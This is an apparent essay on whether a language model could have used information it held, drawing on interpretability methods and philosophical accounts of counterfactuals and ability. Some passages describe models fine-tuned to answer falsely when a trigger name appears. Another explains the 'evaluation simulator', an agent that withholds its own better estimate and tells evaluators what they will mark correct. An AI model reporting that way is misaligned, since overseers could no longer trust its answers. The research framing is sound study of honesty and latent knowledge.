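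Researchers test whether a model uses the information it holds by changing its internal states and observing the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased information from BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the text around them. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, and removed the component the probe relied on from every state. A new probe could often detect the property elsewhere in the state, so they repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned states to the layer that predicts words.

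Any damage to the states might hurt the predictions, so they also removed the same number of components at random.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasing | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction before erasing | After erasing | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities, such as people and places | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
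| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, so the layer held that information, but erasing it did not hurt the model's performance. Across all six properties in the experiment, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasing the property hurt performance. The boundaries may be left over from an earlier layer that used them.

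The results also depend on the task. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains the 94% accuracy. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. So BERT apparently used the boundaries slightly when it had to guess the word.

Erasing too much can also mislead. To remove the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to take out 738 components, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. They concluded that BERT needs this information, but removing as many components at random lowered accuracy to 12.3%. Erasing too little can make information look unnecessary when the model needs it. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. A copy may survive elsewhere in the state, or in a nonlinear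 form that linear probes miss, and the model may still use it.

A successful erasure can show whether a model was using a piece of information, but not whether it could have used it. If erasing information about a patient's allergy from the model's states leaves its prescriptions unchanged, the model was probably not using that information, though an added sentence in the prompt might have led it to do so.

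Researchers can also swap states between runs, a method known as activation patching. They might run a model on the penicillin note and on its bee-sting copy, then insert a state from the first run into the second. If the model now avoids penicillin, its later layers were using something in that state. But if the model prescribes the same drug for both patients, moving an entire layer's states from one run to the other can't change the prescription, because the later layers then repeat exactly what they did in the run the states came from. To learn whether the model could use the information, researchers have to put a state somewhere it doesn't normally go.

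*Before the Word* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues of questions with an unstated middle step. To say where the writer of *Middlemarch* was born, for example, a model first has to identify George Eliot. The models worked out the middle step in early layers and took the second step in late ones. When the researchers copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the wrong answers became right. The copying added no new facts, so the model probably had both facts but too few layers left to combine them. However, the copied state passes through some layers twice, which adds computation. Under the variant test's resource condition, the result is therefore good evidence of what the model held, but weaker evidence of what it could have done in a single pass.

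### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines probes and interventions into criteria for saying that a model's internal states represent a property of its input:

- Information: the states carry information about the property. Researchers can check this by training a probe that predicts the property on new inputs.
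- Use: the system uses this information to do its task. If researchers make the states less informative about the property and leave everything else in them alone, the output should get worse in the way they would expect.
- Misrepresentation: a state can be wrong about the property. If researchers correct it and leave everything else alone, the output should improve.

Erasing information shows that a model was using it only if the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information that the subject is singular changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the output may have got worse, but the intervention must have disturbed something else.

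Harding illustrates misrepresentation with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT wrongly classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. She can adjust BERT's internal state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the result supports her explanation. Both kinds of intervention are hard to do cleanly, because researchers can't test every other property they might have disturbed, and no single probe decodes the states exactly as the model's later layers do. Harding therefore recommends training several probes and treats the criteria as an ideal that experiments approximate.

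Other philosophers dispute parts of this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes criteria close to those of information and use, but considers the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs. Tying representation to a task is an advantage when judging what a system could have taken into account, because the variant test is also tied to a task.

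Correcting a state usually fails to show possible use because it breaks the no-supply condition. To push the states toward "allergic" for allergic patients only, the tester has to know who is allergic, and the correction gives the model that information. If the prescription changes, the later layers can act on the allergy once it arrives in the right form, but we still don't know whether the model could have got it into that form. A fairer test would make the same change for every patient, such as amplifying whatever allergy signal the states already contain, and then check that the bee-sting patients still get penicillin.

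### Knowledge that models hold but don't state

Researchers have built models for which it is known whether the model holds the correct answer, uses it and is able to use it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Even with the name present, linear probes could usually read the correct answer from the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in ranking accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the ones used to train the probe. With "Bob" in the prompt, such a model holds the answer but doesn't state it. Removing the name is a tiny change that gives no information about the answer, yet it makes the model answer truthfully. The probe alone would not have shown whether the model could have answered correctly.

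Ordinary models show a similar gap, though it is harder to interpret. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They defined knowledge as the share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher.

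They compared a linear probe, trained on other facts, with three "external" scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. On average, the probe beat the best external score by 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

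One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three of them correctly, and the probe ranked all eight. For 7.2% of all questions, the probe ranked every pair correctly but the model never produced a correct answer.

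Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if the probe beats every possible external score, but they tested only three. Asking the model "True or false?" closed much of the gap for Llama, so a better question might close more. They also tried to use the hidden knowledge to improve the model's answers, with mixed results. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the list. The experiment therefore mostly shows an ability to recognize correct answers, which is easier than producing them.

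Using the hospital cases from *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate the hazards their model flagged from those it missed. Given one of each, the classifier identified which was which about 81% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model "knows that it knows" and still fails to act. A simpler explanation is that missed hazards tend to differ from flagged ones, perhaps by being less obvious, and that the classifier detects the difference.

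Larger models appear to hold most of the facts they get wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts in its test, but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answer directly. They failed most often on obscure facts and on questions that reverse the usual direction of a relation. When the models could reason before answering, they failed on only 11% to 12%. Reasoning adds no outside facts, so the models evidently could recall many of the missing ones when allowed more computation. Nobody has yet shown that they could have recalled the rest.

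*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall by giving a model the first token of the correct answer and letting it finish. This needs no access to internal states, but it supplies part of the answer, so the researchers also give the model the first tokens of equally likely wrong answers of the same type. Comparing the results helps to separate recall from a general tendency to complete any first token the model is given. It doesn't show that the model could have found the correct first token unaided.

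Whether any of this counts as knowledge depends on the definition. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from philosophy to language models. The strictest requires a model to believe everything that follows logically from a fact, which people don't do either. A more practical one requires only that the belief lead to correct predictions on relevant matters. In the paper's survey of about 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions. Saying that a model "holds" a fact is a weaker claim than saying it knows the fact under any of these definitions, because holding doesn't require belief.

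### A formal account of honest reporting

Using a belief when answering is close to what we ordinarily mean by honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how the variables in a situation affect one another. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the score that the agent is trained to maximize. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent has access to that variable when it decides. The agent may still ignore the variable, so the arrow shows access but not use.

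In their main example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Let Y be whether the sun was shining, which neither the system nor its developers observe, and let D be the system's answer. One diagram, M*, describes the real world, and another, M^A, describes the world as the agent believes it to be. The answer D = y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, given what it observes:

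Pr_{M^A}(Y = y | pa^D) ≥ Pr_{M^A}(Y = ŷ | pa^D) for every possible value ŷ

Here pa^D stands for the values of the variables with arrows into D. Suppose the rain gauge indicates rain, but the agent has learned that a nearby sprinkler sets off the gauge, and its model gives sunshine a probability of 80%. The honest answer is "sunny", even if the sky turns out to have been overcast. Suppose also that the developers don't know about the sprinkler and would mark "sunny" as wrong. An agent that gives the answer it expects them to mark as correct will say "not sunny". It holds the better estimate but doesn't use it in its answer. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

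They prove that if the agent can learn to predict the mistakes the evaluator makes during training, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions will be an evaluation simulator. Even with perfect feedback during training, a method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. Training a truthful reporter is therefore a problem in its own right.

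These definitions take M^A as given. To apply them to a real network, a tester would first have to find out what the network believes about the sunshine, and a probe that reads "sunny" from the network's states might be doing the inference itself. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If nothing in the network corresponds to "sunshine", the definition doesn't determine what an honest answer would be.

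## Which variants count as nearby

The variant test needs a changed copy of the system because the original, run again under the same conditions, would give the same output. In a neural network, the same parameters and prompt always produce the same numbers. Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, but a tester who restarts the random number generator from the same starting value, called the seed, gets the same words again. (Rounding can differ slightly between machines, but then the conditions aren't the same.) So if a model recommended amoxicillin-clavulanate, that model couldn't have recommended anything else given the same record, prompt and seed. The tester therefore has to decide what to change.

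### What "could" means for a program

Anna Salamon, an AI safety researcher, discussed this puzzle in a 2009 series of blog posts. Many programs choose by comparing options. A chess program, for example, lists the moves it "could" make, estimates what "would" follow from each, and plays the one with the highest estimate. But the program is deterministic, so it was always going to play that move, and its estimates for the other moves describe events that can't happen. Salamon treats "could" as a label on the items in the program's list. A programmer can attach that label to any list, so the remaining question is which lists, and which ways of estimating what "would" follow, lead to good choices.

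One commenter replied that the other moves are still possible from the program's point of view, because it doesn't yet know which move it will choose. That may explain how a program can deliberate, but it doesn't help a tester, who has already seen the output.

In *Decision theory*, the third post in the series, Salamon uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of giving one variable a new value and recalculating everything that depends on it. The method leaves open which variable to change, and the choice matters in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor scans an agent and puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. The agent can then take either the closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds a smaller sum. If we change only the agent's action, the prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes always looks better. If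 we change the agent's internal circuitry, which the predictor scanned, the prediction changes too, and taking one box looks better. Salamon also considers changing the output of the abstract computation that the agent carries out. This also favors taking one box, and it changes what other agents do if they run the same computation.

A tester of a language model has a similar choice. Changing only the action would mean replacing "amoxicillin-clavulanate" with "azithromycin" in the output. Any system would pass that test, even a broken one, because the new text doesn't depend on the note. The variant test instead changes something that affects the output, such as the prompt or the parameters, and lets the system compute the result.

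### The most similar world

The philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed in the 1940s that counterfactuals depend on unstated background facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," about a match that nobody struck. This assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry. It can't also assume that the match stayed unlit, although that is also true. Goodman found no way to specify which facts to keep without relying on further counterfactuals.

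Stalnaker (1968) proposed in *A Theory of Conditionals* that "If A, then B" is true if B is true in the possible world where A is true and that otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. A "selection function" picks this world, and Stalnaker's logic puts only a few conditions on the function. For example, A must be true in the selected world, and if A is true in the actual world, the function must select the actual world. Many functions meet these conditions, and Stalnaker leaves the choice among them to context.

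David Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest. According to his *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the counterfactual "if A held, B would hold" is true if some world where both hold is more similar to ours overall than any world where A holds and B doesn't.

Overall similarity can't just mean looking alike. Suppose that Richard Nixon had a button that launched nuclear missiles, and that he never pressed it. Most people would accept that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet, as the philosopher Kit Fine objected, a world where he pressed the button and the signal died in the wire would look much more like ours. Lewis replied with a ranking of what matters for similarity:

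1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which the two worlds match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

The world where Nixon presses the button and starts a war needs one small violation of our laws of nature, such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and matches ours exactly until then. Stopping the signal after he presses the button takes a second violation, and the resulting world still resembles ours only approximately afterward, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button.

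The dead signal example has a counterpart in models. Suppose someone adds a rule that withholds penicillins from one patient, identified by her record number. This variant treats everyone else exactly as before, so it behaves more like the original than any variant that reads notes properly. If resemblance in behavior decided which variant was nearest, the variant with the added rule would be the nearest, even though the rule doesn't use the note at all.

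Lewis's account also explains why a tester may edit a parameter without asking how it would have acquired the new value. In one of his examples, Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still angry, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so someone could argue that if he had asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would have helped. Lewis calls this reasoning backtracking. We usually avoid it by keeping the past as it was and supposing that Jim somehow asked anyway.

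A backtracking tester would argue that a parameter could have had a different value only if training had been different, which would have changed many other parameters too. On Lewis's standard reading, the tester changes only that parameter and keeps the training history and the other parameters fixed. This requires a small violation of the laws of nature, which Lewis calls a miracle, but on a computer the tester can make the change with one line of code.

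### Setting a variable and tracing the effects

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, does without comparisons between whole worlds. He describes a situation by a model M, in which an equation for each variable determines its value from other variables and from background conditions u. To find what Y would have been if X had been x, we delete the equation for X, put X = x in its place, and solve the remaining equations:

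Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

The left side is the value that Y would have had, and M_x is the model with the one equation replaced. If we don't know u, we first infer it from what actually happened. This procedure handles the Nixon example easily. We set the button to "pressed", leave the wiring alone, and the result is a war. We don't have to consider the dead signal, because pressing the button doesn't require it.

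For a language model, u includes the patient's record and the seed, and a tester who kept a log can look up both. Keeping the seed fixed is like keeping the coin toss fixed in a well-known puzzle. You decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, so it seems that you would have won if you had bet. Lewis's ranking has trouble supporting this judgment, because the coin lands after the two worlds diverge. In Pearl's framework, we can treat the toss as a background condition that doesn't depend on the bet, so its outcome stays the same.

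The philosopher James Woodward, who developed a similar account, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that such a change has to be "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through the variable it sets. Giving patients a useless drug may help them through the placebo effect, but that doesn't show that the drug works. Similarly, a new prompt such as "Check the notes for drug reactions" might just make a model cautious about every prescription. The bee-sting copies in the allergy trial are there to detect this.

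Pearl regards similarity as an afterthought, but anyone using his account has to choose the variables, which of them to set and what values to give them. Woodward (2007) acknowledges that deciding which changes count as interventions plays the same role as Lewis's similarity measure. The original version of Pearl's account also needs a definite change. Pearl (2017) says in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that it excludes suppositions such as "had X been x₁ or x₂", which the closest-world account can evaluate. "If the parameters had been slightly different" is a supposition of this kind, with an enormous number of alternatives. The paper extends the account to such suppositions by borrowing a technique that shifts probability among possible worlds.

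### The two accounts applied to one model

A model with two parameters shows how the accounts differ. It gives a penicillin a score of b + wn, where n is 1 if the note describes a penicillin reaction and 0 if it describes a bee sting. It prescribes the drug if the score is above zero. At first b = 1 and w = 0, so the score is 1 for every patient and the note makes no difference.

Consider the claim "If this model had not prescribed a penicillin to the allergic patient, it would have used the note." Three changes make the first half true:

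| Change | Score with penicillin reaction | Score with bee sting | Uses the note? | Straight-line distance | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| w from 0 to −1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| b to 0.5 and w to −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.71 | 2 |

By straight-line distance, the nearest variant that withholds the drug changes both parameters and uses the note, so the claim is true for both Stalnaker and Lewis. If we count changed parameters instead, changing b ties with changing w. The claim is then false for Lewis, because no variant that uses the note is nearer than every variant that withholds the drug without using it. For Stalnaker, its truth depends on which tied variant the selection function picks, which his conditions don't settle. On the interventionist account, each row has a definite result, but the claim doesn't specify which row to calculate.

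The variant test instead checks whether any variant within the limit uses the note, even if a nearer variant withholds the drug for some other reason. It also differs from the view that an ability is itself a counterfactual, roughly that you can do what you would do if you tried. With a limit of 1 on either measure, changing w satisfies the distance and use conditions, but it might fail the no-supply condition, because setting w to −1 by hand arguably teaches the model the rule about penicillin reactions.

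In other cases, the two accounts disagree. Woodward describes one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, which we can adapt to a network. Suppose an internal state C causes a prescription E both directly and through each of n other components. Would E still have occurred if all n components had been inactive? An interventionist switches them off and leaves C alone, so C still causes E directly. On Lewis's ranking, switching them off separately takes n small miracles, while removing C takes only one and turns them all off. If n is large, the nearest world is therefore one without C, and E doesn't occur. Researchers who switch off parts of a network are asking the interventionist's question, and Lewis's answer would mislead them about what those parts do.

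### Four ways to measure a change

Parameter distance is the simplest measure. We take the change in each parameter, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. The result depends partly on how the network happens to be arranged, as a slightly larger example shows:

score = max(0, 3x₁) − max(0, 3x₂) + b

Here x₁ is how well a penicillin suits the infection, and x₂ is how strongly the note warns against it. The network has two hidden units, the small calculations between input and output. The first has input weights (3, 0) and output weight 1, and the second has input weights (0, 3) and output weight −1. The bias b is 0.01. As before, the model prescribes the drug if the score is above zero.

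Swapping the two units, along with their output weights, changes each of the four input weights by 3, so the input weights move a distance of √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. Including the output weights, the total distance is about 6.6. But the network still adds up the same two terms, so every score stays the same. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ such arrangements, and they all compute the same function.

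For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the score is 3 − 3 + 0.01 = 0.01, so the model prescribes a penicillin. Lowering b to −0.01 moves the parameters by 0.02, but the score becomes −0.01 and the model withholds the drug. On the bee-sting copy, where x₂ = 0, the score falls from 3.01 to 2.99 and the model still prescribes the drug. This tiny change therefore makes the prescription depend on the note, while the full swap, which is more than 300 times as large, has no effect. Swapping only the output weights moves the parameters by 2.8, less than half as far as the full swap, and reverses almost every decision.

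| Change | Parameter distance | Training needed | Difference in behavior | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap both units completely | 6.6 | Training has no reason to do this | None | Very short |
| Lower b from 0.01 to −0.01 | 0.02 | Perhaps one small step | Only borderline patients | Very short |
| Swap only the output weights | 2.8 | Training on reversed answers | Almost all patients | Very short |

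A tester can remove the effect of rearrangement by matching corresponding units before measuring. The parameters can also differ in other ways that don't affect the function. If we multiply the first unit's input weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the function is unchanged, but the parameters move by about 27.

The Codex definition and its later revision both rely on the amount of training, which is closer to how developers change models. But a thousand training steps can change a model less than one large step, and a few training examples can contain the very fact in question. The amount of training also depends on how hard the new parameters are to find, as well as on the size of the change. For example, somebody who already knows that b is the parameter to lower can lower it by hand, with no training.

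The tester could measure difference in behavior as the share of cases in which two versions give different answers. This measure correctly puts the full swap at zero, but it depends on which cases the tester includes, and it favors the patch for a single record number. It also counts a variant's improvements as differences. If 10% of patients have an allergy that the original ignores, a variant that uses every note has to treat about 10% of patients differently, so a limit of 5% would exclude it. The tester can avoid this by measuring behavior only on patients whose notes shouldn't affect the prescription.

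Description length is the number of bits in the shortest instructions for turning S into S′. It puts prompts and parameter changes on a common scale. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word takes about 13.3 bits, so "check the notes for drug reactions" takes about 80 bits. Fine-tuning may alter billions of parameters, but the instructions need only include the training program and its data. Fifty training records of 500 words each take about 330,000 bits before compression.

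However, the output-weight swap shows that a drastic change can have a short description. The length also depends on the language of the instructions, since "use the stronger model's parameters" is short in any language that has a name for those parameters. No general method can find the shortest description, so the tester measures the shortest one found so far. Besides measuring the size of a change, researchers also use description length to detect whether the change supplied information.

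### Is the verdict arbitrary?

If different measures give different verdicts, a tester could seemingly get either verdict by choosing the measure. Suppose that every prompt in the allergy trial had failed and only fine-tuning on 50 records had worked. A tester who set a limit of 1,000 bits would have found no suitable variant, but one who set a limit of 100 training examples would have concluded from the same experiments that the model could have used the notes.

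Lewis answered a similar complaint by accepting that counterfactuals are vague. It can be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had commanded in the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his knowledge of weapons. Lewis also advised starting with counterfactuals we already know to be true or false and working out what kind of similarity explains them. This works for Nixon's button because people agree that pressing it would have caused a nuclear war. It usually doesn't work for a language model, because people are disputing whether the counterfactual is true.

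Testers can partly address this problem by testing their measure and limit on models whose abilities they already know, such as the password-locked models. If those models count as able, and models never trained on the task count as unable, the measure and limit have some independent support, though ordinary models may differ.

A more general reply is that the purpose of the question can determine how to measure nearness. A hospital that can edit only the prompt should measure it in words or bits of prompt. The developer in Christiano's setting, whose scores adjust a model in small steps, should measure how much training separates the model from one that uses the information. A company deciding whether to publish a model's parameters should set a limit on cost, because it needs to know what an outsider with a realistic budget could get the model to do.

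This reply is good, but it means that "could this model have used the note?" has no single answer. The hospital can truthfully say no and the developer yes, because they are considering different sets of variants. The answer depends on the purpose as well as the model. A purpose also rarely sets an exact limit, since nothing about the developer's situation makes 100 examples right and 200 wrong.

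A tester can make manipulation harder by choosing the measure before the experiment and reporting the smallest successful change instead of only a yes or no. Reporting several measures separately is also better than merging them into one score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Morreau has used a theorem about voting systems to argue that every method of combining separate respects of similarity into an overall ranking has problems. Some verdicts hardly depend on which measure is chosen. For example, if one added sentence is enough and the other prescriptions stay the same, the variant is near on all four measures.

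### What an optimal system would respond to

Another way to avoid choosing a distance is to ask which information the best possible decision-maker would respond to. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, call this a response incentive. They use causal influence diagrams, the same kind of graph that Friedl and colleagues use to define honesty. A policy is a rule for turning what the agent observes into a decision, and an optimal policy is one that achieves the highest expected score. There is a response incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some value x and some setting ε of the chance factors give

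D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

D(ε) is the decision the policy normally makes, and D_x(ε) is its decision after someone sets X to x. The definition therefore applies Pearl's kind of intervention to the information and leaves the decision-maker unchanged.

In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well on a test. The number of graduate students in the class affects attendance, and the lecturer knows it, so there is a response incentive on that number. There is none on the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which have no bearing on the test, or on students' illnesses, which matter but which the lecturer can't know in advance.

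The diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. X has to affect something the agent observes, and the decision has to affect the score. The observation also has to be one that could give the agent information about the score that its other observations don't. An earlier definition implied that a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the altimeter is broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues exclude such cases, much as the variant test excludes a note that never reached the model.

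The two tests can still give opposite results. Suppose the hospital encrypts its allergy notes, always with the same key, and the model has no other source for the allergies. An optimal policy can be any function from observations to decisions, however hard to compute, so the optimal policies decrypt the notes. This creates a response incentive on the notes, even though no nearby variant of an ordinary model could read them. Now suppose the notes are readable, but the structured allergy field always contains the same information. Some optimal policies use only the field, so there is no response incentive on the notes, even if the model could easily use them.

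An overseer who wants a model to act to the best of its ability needs both tests, because some facts the model could use don't affect the best achievable score.

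## What "could have" means: accounts of ability

Philosophers have long explained what people can do by asking what they would do if something were different, much as the variant test does with a changed system. The best-known version is the simple conditional analysis of ability:

X can do A if and only if X would do A if X tried to do A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) finds a similar idea in David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines. G. E. Moore's 1912 version used "chose" instead of "tried". Kittle (2023) explains in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that later philosophers preferred "tried" because people do many things without first choosing to, and choosing can even interfere with a skilled performance.

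The analysis gets most everyday cases right. A swimmer who tried to cross a pool would succeed, and a non-swimmer wouldn't. But some people who have an ability still fail when they try, and others can't try, even though they would succeed if they did.

### The missed putt

J. L. Austin described a failure of the first kind in a footnote to *Ifs and Cans*, a 1956 lecture. He misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. It isn't true that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. Nor does he mean that he would have holed it in better conditions, since he is talking about the conditions exactly as they were. The conditional "he would have holed it if he had tried" is also false on Stalnaker's theory, because the golfer did try, so the closest world in which he tries is our own, where he missed.

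Austin says that, on the ordinary notion of ability, an ability can fail now and then for no reason. One could object that something must have caused the miss, so the golfer couldn't have holed the putt. Austin answers that this objection relies on a modern belief that everything has an explanation, which is not part of the ordinary notion.

Austin's answer doesn't apply to a language model, because a tester who logged the seed can reproduce the failure exactly. Suppose the model withholds penicillins from our patient in 80% of runs with different seeds when "check the notes for drug reactions" is added to the prompt. A tester who runs this variant once has a 20% chance of seeing the model fail and wrongly concluding that it can't use the note. Three independent runs would all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

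A tester checking for an ability should therefore vary the seed. This fits the philosopher Romy Jaster's "success view", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Roughly, an agent can do A if she does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sets such a proportion for models with its upper threshold.

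### Agents who cannot try

In Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample, by contrast, the conditional is true but the person lacks the ability. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and can't bring himself to touch one. Yet nothing is wrong with his hands, so if he had chosen to take one, he would have. Roderick Chisholm raised a similar objection.

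Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, call the man in the example Larry and explain that the conditional is true because, in the closest world where he tries to take a red candy, he doesn't have the phobia. They also mention a man in a coma, who would take a walk if he tried to, because he would have to be awake to try. In both cases, supposing that the person tries removes what stops him.

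A variant can remove an obstacle in the same way. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to act on free-text notes, because they sometimes contain errors, and no prompt can override this training. A tester then fine-tunes the model on 50 records about other drugs, and it starts using the penicillin note. If 50 records count as a small change, this variant passes the test. But the hospital can edit only the prompt, so the verdict would mislead the hospital about the model it received.

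Chisholm tried to repair the conditional analysis by adding that nothing may causally rule out the agent's trying. Kittle uses an example to show that this condition is too weak. Kasumi is deciding whether to ride her bike or read a novel. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone in the next few minutes to say that she has won a car in a draw she doesn't know she entered. She would only have to confirm her details to claim it. The phone doesn't ring. Nothing ruled out her trying to claim the car, and she would have got it if she had tried, but claiming it wasn't in her power. Chisholm's condition would exclude even less for language models, because they usually give almost any text some tiny probability.

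Kittle also thinks Lehrer's example shows that the analysis is circular. On the most plausible view of trying, to try to do A is to act with the aim of doing A. So whether Larry can try to take a candy is another question about what Larry can do, and the analysis explains one ability by assuming another. The variant test avoids this circularity because a tester can measure the distance between two versions of a model without already knowing what either can do.

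### Abilities that a test removes or hides

Dispositions, such as fragility, raise a similar problem. On the simple analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Most philosophers think two kinds of case refute this analysis. C. B. Martin described the first kind in 1994. A crystal glass that would turn into steel just before anything hit it is fragile now, yet it wouldn't break. Philosophers call whatever makes the disposition vanish a fink. Mark Johnston called the second kind masking. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing keeps it from breaking. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that Choi's and Gundersen's defenses of the analysis both fail.

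The change that produces a variant can act as a fink. Suppose a patient's record fills the prompt to its limit, and the hospital's software makes room for new text by cutting the oldest note. If the oldest note is the one about penicillin, adding "check the notes for drug reactions" deletes it. The tester can catch this by reading the final prompt, which no longer contains the same facts. Fine-tuning can do less visible damage. Training on records about aspirin and codeine might teach the model to read notes but also disturb its knowledge that amoxicillin-clavulanate is a penicillin. The variant would then fail because it had lost knowledge the original had. The tester could detect this by asking both versions which family the drug belongs to.

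Masks can come from the software around the model. Suppose the hospital's system replaces any drug that isn't on an approved list with amoxicillin-clavulanate, and azithromycin isn't on the list. A variant that reads the note and chooses azithromycin will look like a failure unless the tester records the model's own answer.

The simple conditional analysis considers only what would happen if the agent tried, so a single fink defeats it. The variant test has some protection against finks because it needs only one variant to succeed, but a mask in the surrounding software can hide the success of every variant at once.

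Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara respond to finks and masks by keeping the link between ability and trying but giving up the simple conditional. Such conditionals fail even for glasses, so the mistake may have been to analyze ability with one. Fara's 2008 definition is that someone has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she has the disposition to do A when, in C, she tries to. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* sums up the approach as the view that abilities are dispositions to do what one intends. On this view, a swimmer tied to a chair can keep her ability to swim, just as the packed glass keeps its fragility. The missed putt is also less of a problem, because someone can have an ability and sometimes fail, just as a fragile glass can survive an occasional knock.

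Randolph Clarke objects that if something outside my control would stop me from doing A, then in an ordinary sense I can't do A, whatever dispositions I have. He also doubts Fara's claim that the view can handle Lehrer's example. The dispositional view also doesn't explain how a tester could tell a masked ability from a missing one. We know that the packed glass is fragile because we have seen other crystal glasses break. A tester may have no comparable experience with a new model.

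### General and specific abilities

One reply to Clarke is that the swimmer in the chair has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability. If she were standing at the service line with a racket and ball, she would have both, because she would have everything she needs to serve.

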